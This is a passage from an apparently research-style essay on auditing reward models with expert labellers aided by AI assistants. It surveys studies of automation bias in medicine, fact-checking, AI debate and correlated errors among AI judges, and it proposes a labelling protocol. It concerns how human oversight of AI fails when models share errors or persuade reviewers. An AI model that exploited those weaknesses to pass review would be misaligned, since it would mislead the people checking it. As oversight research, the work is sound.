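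The wrong suggestions didn't make these crowd workers measurably worse. They may have had less room to get worse, since they answered so few of these questions correctly on their own. The test set was also small, at 122 questions. But Xu and colleagues found that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was correct, and that on tedious tasks they used suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking them. Xu and colleagues caution that the results could be very different with experts.

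### Whether expertise protects against wrong advice

Experts can independently check a suggestion, so expertise should help. The best-known test of this is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI system, but the researchers had made the system up. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI support in medicine, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

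| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups performed almost identically. That result matters as much to an auditor as the errors do, because a trial run in which the assistant happened to be right would have given no reason to pay for experienced readers.

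The drop from 82.3 to 45.5 percent may overstate the harm done by wrong advice, however. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not test radiologists without AI. The correct suggestions may have lifted the first column above what the radiologists would have managed alone, and unaided readers might also have got some of the 12 mammograms wrong. The gap is so large that wrong advice very likely did some damage, particularly as the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong rather than using a real system, which would fail on difficult images, but the experiment can't show how much. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings.

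A smaller study that Sánchez describes includes the missing comparison. Ten professional readers from Britain's National Health Service breast-screening programme interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the readers could evidently find many of these cancers but missed them when the AI did not flag them. An expert may similarly take a review that finds no problems as approval. The exact figures are unreliable because the study had only ten readers and its test set deliberately included many AI errors.

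### Physicians and wrong language-model advice

Unlike a rating on a scale, a language model's mistaken advice can come with reasons. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

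Three other physicians, who didn't know which group they were marking, scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent with unaltered advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was correct fell from 90.5 to 76.1 percent. These figures cover all six cases, but the flawed set contained errors in only three. If those errors didn't affect performance on the other three cases, they lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

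Using the model was optional for these physicians, and about 70 percent in both groups consulted it, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it, but the course didn't fully protect them from wrong advice. The trial also had no group without advice, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than good advice, but not how wrong advice compares with none.

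The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support greatly increased their chance of making a correct decision, while incorrect support reduced their accuracy below the unaided level. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. That deference is a concern for auditors, who use AI assistants because the outputs are hard to check.

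Sánchez summarises an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as an AI system's or a human expert's. A human colleague who shared a verdict beforehand might therefore influence an expert about as much as an AI assistant would. But in an audit, one assistant can give the same wrong advice to every expert on the panel.

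### Agreement is not always adoption

Studies often overstate the rate at which AI misleads people because they count every wrong answer that matches the AI's, including mistakes that people would have made alone.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that thirteen board-certified family physicians in Madrid held with simulated patients. In a random 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and showed the physician possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it also listened and generated diagnoses but did not show them to the physician. For the consultations where the assistant was wrong, the researchers could then measure how often the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in each group.

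When the physicians could see the wrong suggestion, they matched it in 55.8 percent of cases, after adjustment for differences between physicians and cases. When they couldn't see it, they still matched it in 38.8 percent, so most of the apparent deference was the same mistake made independently. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the advice's effect, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +37. The study therefore leaves open whether the physicians over-relied on the assistant, but it does show that a large overlap in errors can exist before anyone sees any advice.

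The physicians did better overall with the assistant, naming the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of assisted consultations, compared with 62.3 percent of unaided ones. The gains were concentrated among the physicians who did worst unaided, while the best showed no clear benefit. On the easiest quarter of cases, assistance appeared to lower accuracy by 7.7 points. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat these subgroup results as exploratory. They ranked physicians and cases by unaided results from the same study, so anyone who had been unlucky without the assistant would seem to improve with it. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its authors' affiliations.

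A larger randomised experiment suggests that specialists can reject most wrong advice when it is presented in certain ways. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, on 20 published cases. Some worked alone, and the rest saw advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4 offered a single wrong diagnosis, with or without step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists gave that diagnosis in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. When it listed five possibilities with a wrong one at the top, they gave that wrong diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases.

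The comparison between formats is less reliable than one might expect from the number of radiologists, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and these weren't always the same cases. Spitzer and colleagues also count any answer that matches the advice as following it, so the rates include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. Even so, the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, so they gained more from the model's correct answers than they lost from its wrong ones.

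### Spotting an error without changing the label

An expert may also recognise that the assistant is wrong without the label showing it. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience rated twelve teaching videos on ten aspects of quality. They were experts in teaching but not necessarily in the subject of each video. They first scored every video alone on a scale from 1 to 5. Then they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, recorded how much they agreed with them, and could revise their own scores.

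The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with planted errors at least two points away from the original. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. The experts flagged 44 percent of the 26 valid planted errors by giving them low agreement, along with 10 percent of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, but flagged even four-point errors, the full length of the scale, only 55 percent of the time.

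The experts seldom acted on what they noticed. They revised 21 percent of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent where it was correct. Of the revised ratings on planted errors, 17 percent moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. Having to commit to a score beforehand probably helped to limit the harm from bad advice, but it may also have limited the benefit of good advice, because experts who stick to their first score keep their own mistakes.

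Some of those mistakes were real. One video on cell division placed DNA replication in prophase I, but it happens earlier, in interphase. The AI judge caught this error after all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one had commented that he or she lacked the knowledge to judge it. Where nobody had tampered with the scores, the experts' average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. However, that reference came from a researcher who had read the AI's comments. The improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 when measured against references built only from the experts' unaided scores. Practice may explain part of it, since no group rated the videos twice without AI.

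The experts also agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues take this as independent evidence that the assistant helps experts judge more consistently. But twelve people who have read the same score and the same reasons will tend to converge whether the score is right or wrong. An auditor who uses agreement between experts to check quality could therefore mistake the AI's influence for a sign of quality.

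### Where specialists resisted advice or gained from it

The experiments above mostly use artificial cases with unusually many AI errors. They show that AI advice can mislead experts, but are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 111 hospital specialists in China. Before a consultation, some patients talked to a chatbot, which sent the specialist a report with a medical history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. If specialists had copied from these reports, their clinical notes should have differed from the notes on patients who hadn't used the chatbot. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant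 difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

The researchers call this result compelling evidence against direct adoption. It is good evidence that the specialists did not copy the AI's advice wholesale, but a weak test of whether they relied on it too much. They spent about 15 seconds on each report and then examined the patient themselves, so they saw little of the advice and had an excellent independent source of information. The researchers also planted no errors, and if the specialists had accepted a few wrong diagnoses, the overall character of their notes would hardly have changed. An expert labelling a long piece of AI-written code has no comparable independent source, and may read the assistant's comments more closely than the code.

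The largest trial in Sánchez's review, MASAI, covered 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Professional readers with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the extra detections did not raise the rate of false alarms. These figures are averages, so readers with AI support could still have overlooked more of the cancers that the AI missed, as happened in the eye-tracking study, as long as they found many more of the others.

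Experts can also err by ignoring correct advice. In another trial that Sánchez covers, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with access and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. Labels from such experts would retain many of their original errors. A small average effect can therefore mean either that the experts hardly used the advice or that its benefits and harms cancelled out.

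Long use of AI may also change how well experts work without it. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI before their centres adopted an AI detection tool. In the three months after adoption, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they still did without it. The study wasn't randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could account for the fall. If AI use caused it, an audit's result would depend on when the experts were tested without AI. Experts who have labelled with an assistant for months may do worse without it than they did at the start, which would make the assistant look more helpful than it would have looked then.

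## Which forms of assistance leave expert judgment independent

If an assistant gives an expert only a verdict, the expert can accept or reject it but has no evidence to check. Seeing the relevant passage or running a test lets the expert reach a conclusion that the assistant missed. What an assistant shows the expert may therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

Answer C from the `/safedir` task is insecure because it applies `commonpath` without resolving links first. If the assistant also overlooks the links, it could present its findings in at least six ways.

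| What the expert sees | How it can help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict: "C is secure" | Saves time when it is right | Offers nothing to check |
| A verdict with reasons: "C is secure because `commonpath` rejects `/safedir_old`" | The expert can check the reason | The reason is true but the verdict is false |
| A confidence score: "90 percent likely to be secure" | Shows where to spend time | The expert may stop looking |
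| Opposing arguments for and against C | One side may raise a flaw the other ignores | Neither side may mention links |
| Evidence alone: the line with the check and the manual's entry on `commonpath` | Saves searching and leaves the conclusion open | The entry on links is missing |
| A test: a script that requests `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` | The result doesn't depend on the assistant's opinion | C passes, which shows nothing about links |

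### Ten ways to present the same fact-check

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They kept the assistant the same and varied what people saw of its work. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users, each labelled accurate or inaccurate by a vote of three trained fact-checkers. The assistant, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A program checked that the quotations appeared in the search results. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence score was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

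The assistant was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, and individual crowd workers on 75.1 percent. But the main comparison covers the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62 percent or lower. It was right on only 60.5 percent of these, and people did better. Jain and colleagues split a pool of crowd workers into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output. They don't report dividing the pool at random, so some of the differences between groups may come from the people and not the assistance.

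| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 percent can be calculated from the other figures in its row. Evidence alone helped raters when the assistant was right and did no visible harm when it was wrong, although the groups were too small to rule out a loss of a few points. Adding the reasoning and verdict nearly doubled the gain, but raters lost about a quarter of their correct answers when the assistant was wrong. Showing the verdict alone also seemed to lower accuracy in those cases, but the drop could be due to chance. When a confidence score was shown with the verdict, the drop was statistically significant.

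"Right" and "wrong" here describe the assistant's final verdict, and Jain and colleagues point out that the quotations may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. If the assistant mostly failed at reasoning, removing the reasoning would remove most of the errors. Evidence from an assistant that fails at searching could be much less safe. For example, an assistant that lacks information about links won't search for a passage about them.

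An auditor who cared only about average accuracy might still prefer verdicts. Suppose the assistant gets 900 of 1,000 items right and the rates in the table apply. Raters would label about 778 items correctly with evidence alone and 819 with reasoning and verdicts. But with reasoning and verdicts, they would correct only 45 of the assistant's 100 errors, compared with 64 with evidence alone.

### What practice and pay changed

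In a later round, raters from the same pool had more fact-checking experience, and their unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences rose from 67.3 to 74.1 percent. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The assistant's full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent. Without the confidence score, the decline was not statistically significant.

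Practised raters could presumably find much of the evidence themselves, so they had less to gain from the assistant, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. Domain experts probably resemble practised raters more than new ones. An auditor who hires experts should therefore expect evidence to help less than it did in the first comparison, unless the items are so hard that even experts don't know where to look.

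Paying raters for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance on the assistant, so lack of effort was evidently not the only cause. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if at least 80 percent of their ratings were correct. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, unaided raters scored 67.1 percent with this bonus and 61.4 percent without it. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences than those who were unaided.

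Jain and colleagues obtained their most accurate labels by accepting the assistant's verdict on sentences where it was confident and giving the rest, with evidence, to people. This method was right on 91.3 percent of all sentences, although some of the raters had already practised. It is a good way to check facts, but an auditor can't use it to build an independent reference standard, because the labels no person reviewed would contain all the assistant's confident errors.

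### Whether reasons help specialists catch errors

In a radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped specialists most, raising their accuracy 12.2 points above that of specialists working alone. A single diagnosis with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but both differences could be due to chance.

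The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong. Their figures give this little support, because radiologists repeated a single wrong diagnosis about as often with reasoning as without it. When the diagnosis was correct, they agreed with it 90.8 percent of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0 percent if it contained errors. If they had been checking the reasoning, they should have agreed less often when it contained errors.

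Part of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75 percent when it gave a single diagnosis and 65 percent for its top suggestion in the list format. The advantage of reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for these differences. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but that also removed many of the cases where help could have made a difference. The trial is good evidence that seeing the assistant's reasoning can raise specialists' average accuracy, but not that it helps them catch the assistant's errors.

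Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians shown a list of five diagnoses stop considering others because the list looks complete. A critique that lists five possible flaws in a piece of code could likewise lead an expert reviewer to stop looking for others.

How well an explanation protects people from over-relying on AI may depend on how easily they can check it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This is a good reason to give experts tests they can run. Following an argument about file paths may take as long as reviewing the code, but creating a link and seeing whether the file opens takes a minute. Jain and colleagues did not include a condition with runnable tests, so the advantage of tests over quotations is an inference.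 An expert also has to read a test before trusting it, because the assistant may have written it to check for the wrong behaviour.

### Confidence scores and effort

A confidence score could help experts spend their time where the assistant is unsure, but it may also lead them to spend less time on its confident errors. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured how much people reduce their effort. In the experiment, 1,501 American adults judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, adjusted to match how often such statements were true. They could also search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers.

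When the AI rated a statement as certain to be true, participants spent about 40 percent less time on it than when the AI put the chance at 50 percent. In a follow-up experiment, showing participants the AI's estimate raised their accuracy from 68.9 to 72.3 percent and reduced their effort by about a tenth, as measured by time, clicks on a search link and reported use of outside sources. The researchers estimated that the quality of the information participants gathered for themselves fell only slightly, mostly on statements that the AI confidently rated false.

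Participants were too reluctant to follow the AI. When it was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had copied its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own information. An earlier study of professional radiologists found instead that the cause was giving the AI's predictions too little weight, so the new results may not carry over to experts.

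In one test, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's probabilities for their share raised overall accuracy by just 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, so withholding the AI's score when it was unsure made almost no difference. Withholding it when the AI is confident would reduce accuracy more, since those predictions are usually right, but experts are also most likely to stop examining the statement themselves when they see a confident score.

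Newer models make this tradeoff sharper. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate on this task than the AI alone. On such tasks, the main reason to keep an expert in an audit is for a judgment that doesn't repeat the AI's errors, which an expert who copies the AI's confident score no longer provides.

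### Opposing arguments

Another way to protect people from a persuasive wrong answer is to show them the case against it. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the first experiments with people, short debates didn't help them answer questions about a text. Later debates worked better than a single adviser when the debaters had access to a text that the judge couldn't read.

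In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged a claim true or false, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, then judged the claim again. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with the single adviser. The adviser had to defend a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time. Debate might have a smaller advantage over an assistant that is usually right.

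Carro and colleagues ran a larger study, with 507 people and debaters built on Claude Opus 4.5. Each question concerned a little-known scientific or technical development and had two possible answers. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group began below the 50 percent that guessing would give. If the debates had only made people doubt their first answers and guess, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points.

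Debate did not help in the fact-checking study. Raters who saw two versions of the assistant's output, one for each verdict, were right 64.9 percent of the time, not significantly different from 67.3 percent without assistance. They didn't over-rely on the assistant, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. Jain and colleagues think raters may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as in any other condition and came from a model that wasn't trained to argue both sides.

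The judges in all three studies were laypeople. Experts might get more out of a debate because they can tell which technical points matter, or less because they already know the main arguments. Debaters that are copies of one model may also overlook the same problem. For example, two copies could argue at length about whether Answer C handles `/safedir_old` correctly without either mentioning links.

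### Judging before seeing the advice

An auditor can also ask experts to commit to a label before they see any help. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation, and notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating.

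According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing methods, such as having people commit to an initial judgment, reduce over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations in an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test with experts, a randomised trial of seventy US physicians. They worked through difficult written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with theirs. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first answered without the AI, using ordinary reference tools, then saw its analysis and could revise their answers.

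Physicians who answered first scored 75 percent alone and 82 percent after revising with the AI. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85 percent, which was not significantly higher, but they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat when the AI is good, and GPT-4 alone scored close to 90 percent on these cases. The trial doesn't establish whether answering first protects against wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and didn't report results separately for the AI's mistakes.

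Answering first doesn't make people immune to persuasion. Everyone in Rahman and colleagues' study answered before hearing any advice, but when a single adviser argued against a correct answer, participants abandoned it about half the time. A more dependable benefit of answering first is that it leaves a record of the unaided judgment. Everett and colleagues kept the physicians' first answers, so they could measure how much the physicians gained from the AI. An auditor who stores the unaided label can likewise see every change the assistant caused, including the mistaken ones.

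An expert's first answer can also influence the assistant. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it used the answer anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines this by giving models a case alone, with an expert's assessment, or with a deliberately poor assessment, and measuring how much of the assessment they repeat. If the assistant repeats an expert's mistake, the expert may take that as confirmation. Running the assistant without showing it the expert's answer prevents this.

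### A labelling protocol

These findings suggest the following procedure for labelling the outputs in an audit.

1. Hide the audited model's scores from the experts and the assistant, and choose an assistant from another developer if possible.
2. Have three experts label each item alone. Each one records a label, a confidence level and a short reason, which nobody can change later.
3. Run the assistant on the item without the experts' answers.
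4. Show each expert the passages, documentation and tests that the assistant found relevant, but no verdict or confidence score. The expert runs the tests, adds at least one of his or her own and records a second label.
5. Reveal the assistant's critique. The expert may change the label again only after confirming the disputed point, for example by running a test or finding the rule that the output breaks.
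6. Take a majority vote without discussion, and keep the labels from every stage.
7. Leave a random share of the items unassisted throughout, so that the effect of the assistance can be measured again as the experts gain practice.

Suppose an expert first approves Answer C. The assistant supplies the manual's entry on `commonpath` and a test with `/safedir_old`, which C passes. The expert has to add another test, so they try a link that points outside the directory and find that C opens the file. When they then read in the critique that C is secure, they already have direct proof that it isn't. If they had read the critique first, they might never have tried the link.

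Researchers have tested only parts of this procedure on domain experts. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial and the teaching experts in Dong and colleagues' study labelled alone before seeing the AI's analysis. The teaching experts rarely changed their scores afterwards, which could limit what the later stages add. The physicians' trial showed why the assistant shouldn't see the expert's first answer, but it didn't test hiding that answer.

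The evidence for showing quotations without a verdict comes from crowd workers, and the practised workers gained nothing from the quotations. The requirements to add a test and to confirm a criticism before acting on it are untested. The evidence for voting comes from laypeople. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before a debate to 62.5 percent after it, while discussion after a debate added nothing. Participants who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all participants.

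The most valuable missing experiment would repeat Jain and colleagues' comparison with specialists judging outputs from their own field, and would include enough assistant errors to measure how many the specialists correct. Until then, an auditor can run a small version on items with known answers before choosing what to show the experts.

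## Why the assistant and the reward model make the same mistakes

Using an assistant and an audited model from different developers is a sensible precaution, but how much it helps depends on why models make the same mistakes. Some causes are specific to one developer, while others affect every developer's models.

### Routes to a shared error

Suppose an assistant finds no fault with Answer C, which applies `commonpath` without resolving links, and the audited reward model scores it highly. Several things could have led both to make this mistake.

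The auditor may have used the same model as both assistant and reward model. Some reward models are language models that can also write critiques, but asking the same model twice doesn't provide an independent check. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this with numerical estimates. One model's repeated estimates vary around an average, and their deviations from it are almost unrelated. Averaging many estimates removes these deviations but not the error in the average, which every estimate shares.

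Different models may have started from the same checkpoint, as CriticGPT, ChatGPT and their reward models did. If that checkpoint had learned the rule about `commonpath` but not the exception for links, they would all have started with the same gap. Their later training overlapped too. The reward model that scored CriticGPT's critiques was also trained on as much ChatGPT data as McAleese and colleagues could process. If it undervalued comments about some kind of flaw, training would have done little to teach CriticGPT to make them.

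The assistant and the reward model may also share mistakes because one learned from the other's outputs, or both learned from the same people. *Preference Leakage*, for example, found that AI judges favoured models trained on the judges' own text. More directly, a reward model trained on comparisons that the assistant labelled would copy the assistant's mistakes. Two models trained on the same human comparisons can both pick up the labellers' habits, such as favouring confident answers.

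Models with no such connection still learn from much of the same public text. If most tutorials recommend `commonpath` and few mention links, models from rival companies could learn the same incomplete rule.

Finally, models may read an ambiguous instruction the same way. The `/safedir` task forbids access to files outside the directory but doesn't say how to treat a link stored inside it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a real example from chemistry. Four models all reported an energy per mole, while the reference answer gave the same quantity per gram, so the models shared a convention about units rather than a gap in chemistry knowledge.

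Using an assistant from a different developer than the reward model's ensures that the two are not the same model, and usually that they were not trained from the same checkpoint. It does little to reduce the overlap in their pretraining text. It also doesn't fix an ambiguous instruction, which the auditor has to rewrite.

### Two measures of overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. This team is different from the one that studied AI peer reviewers.

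Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead compare two models' agreement on all questions with the agreement expected of unrelated models that are equally accurate. Their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the average probability that both models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. For questions with $k$ options, the expected agreement is

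$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{k-1}$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option, assuming that all wrong options are equally attractive. A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means that the models agree only as much as their accuracy predicts, and 1 means that they always agree.

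Suppose models X, Y and Z each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers.

| | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 640 |
| Only one right | 200 | 320 |
| Both wrong, same option | 60 | 24 |
| Both wrong, different options | 40 | 16 |
| Agreement when both err | 60% | 60% |
| Chance-adjusted similarity ($\kappa_p$) | 0.31 | 0.03 |
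| Error correlation | 0.38 | 0.00 |

X and Y pick the same option on 760 questions, and unrelated models would do so on about 653. Their similarity is therefore (0.760 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.31. X and Z are both wrong on 40 questions, exactly the number expected by chance, so their error correlation is zero. But when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option as often as X and Y do.

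This difference matters for reward models because a judge that compares two answers has only one way to be wrong. Any two judges that both err will agree, so the measure Kim and colleagues use would always be 100 percent. With two options, $\kappa_p$ depends only on whether the judges are right or wrong on the same items. An auditor who works with pairwise labels should therefore use $\kappa_p$ or the error correlation.

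### More accurate models err more alike

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards. On Helm, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, where most of the 12,032 questions have ten options, pairs of the 349 models did so 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent by chance.

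Two models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm, and sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more, even after adjustment for these factors. On Helm, agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, over twice the effect of sharing a developer. An auditor can't always tell which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

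Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in 130 models from HuggingFace's leaderboard, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, especially among models trained to follow instructions. They don't establish why, but they doubt that question difficulty explains the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

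### Judges from different companies

Choosing between two answers is closer to what a reward model does. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured error correlation on 400 preference pairs from RewardBench.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |

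The three judges from different companies shared more of their errors than the three from Google. Across all six frontier models, the average correlation was about the same between companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). Between a frontier model and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07. A weaker assistant might therefore give an auditor more independent errors, but it would also make many more errors overall.

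Judges with a common origin still tend to make more similar errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

Reward models usually return a score without reasons, while critique models write reasons, so they may fail in different places. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined a similar contrast by comparing two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. All five judges applied the same written criteria to the same 5,003 items from benchmarks with human judgments.

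On each of seven sets with graded scales, the researchers took the 12 errors about which the decision model was most confident. The language models gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 96.0 percent of their verdicts on these items, and the same wrong grade as the Decider in 86.5 percent. If the errors were independent, these rates would be about 50 and 48 percent. This baseline is how often each judge gave that wrong grade on other items with the same criterion and human label, so it accounts for judges that are strict in general. Larger models from the same three vendors repeated nearly as many of the errors, 94.8 percent for Jev and 79.8 percent for the Decider.

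These shared errors could have several causes. The Decider's training data included human labels from HelpSteer2, one of the benchmarks in the test, and its released training code uses an OpenAI model to label synthetic examples. Jev's training data are undisclosed. The human labels were also often debatable. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of them. On those 62 items, the judges may have shared a reasonable reading that the raters' average didn't reflect. On a set of learners' essays, however, the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than the baseline predicts.

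### What reward models inherit from their base models

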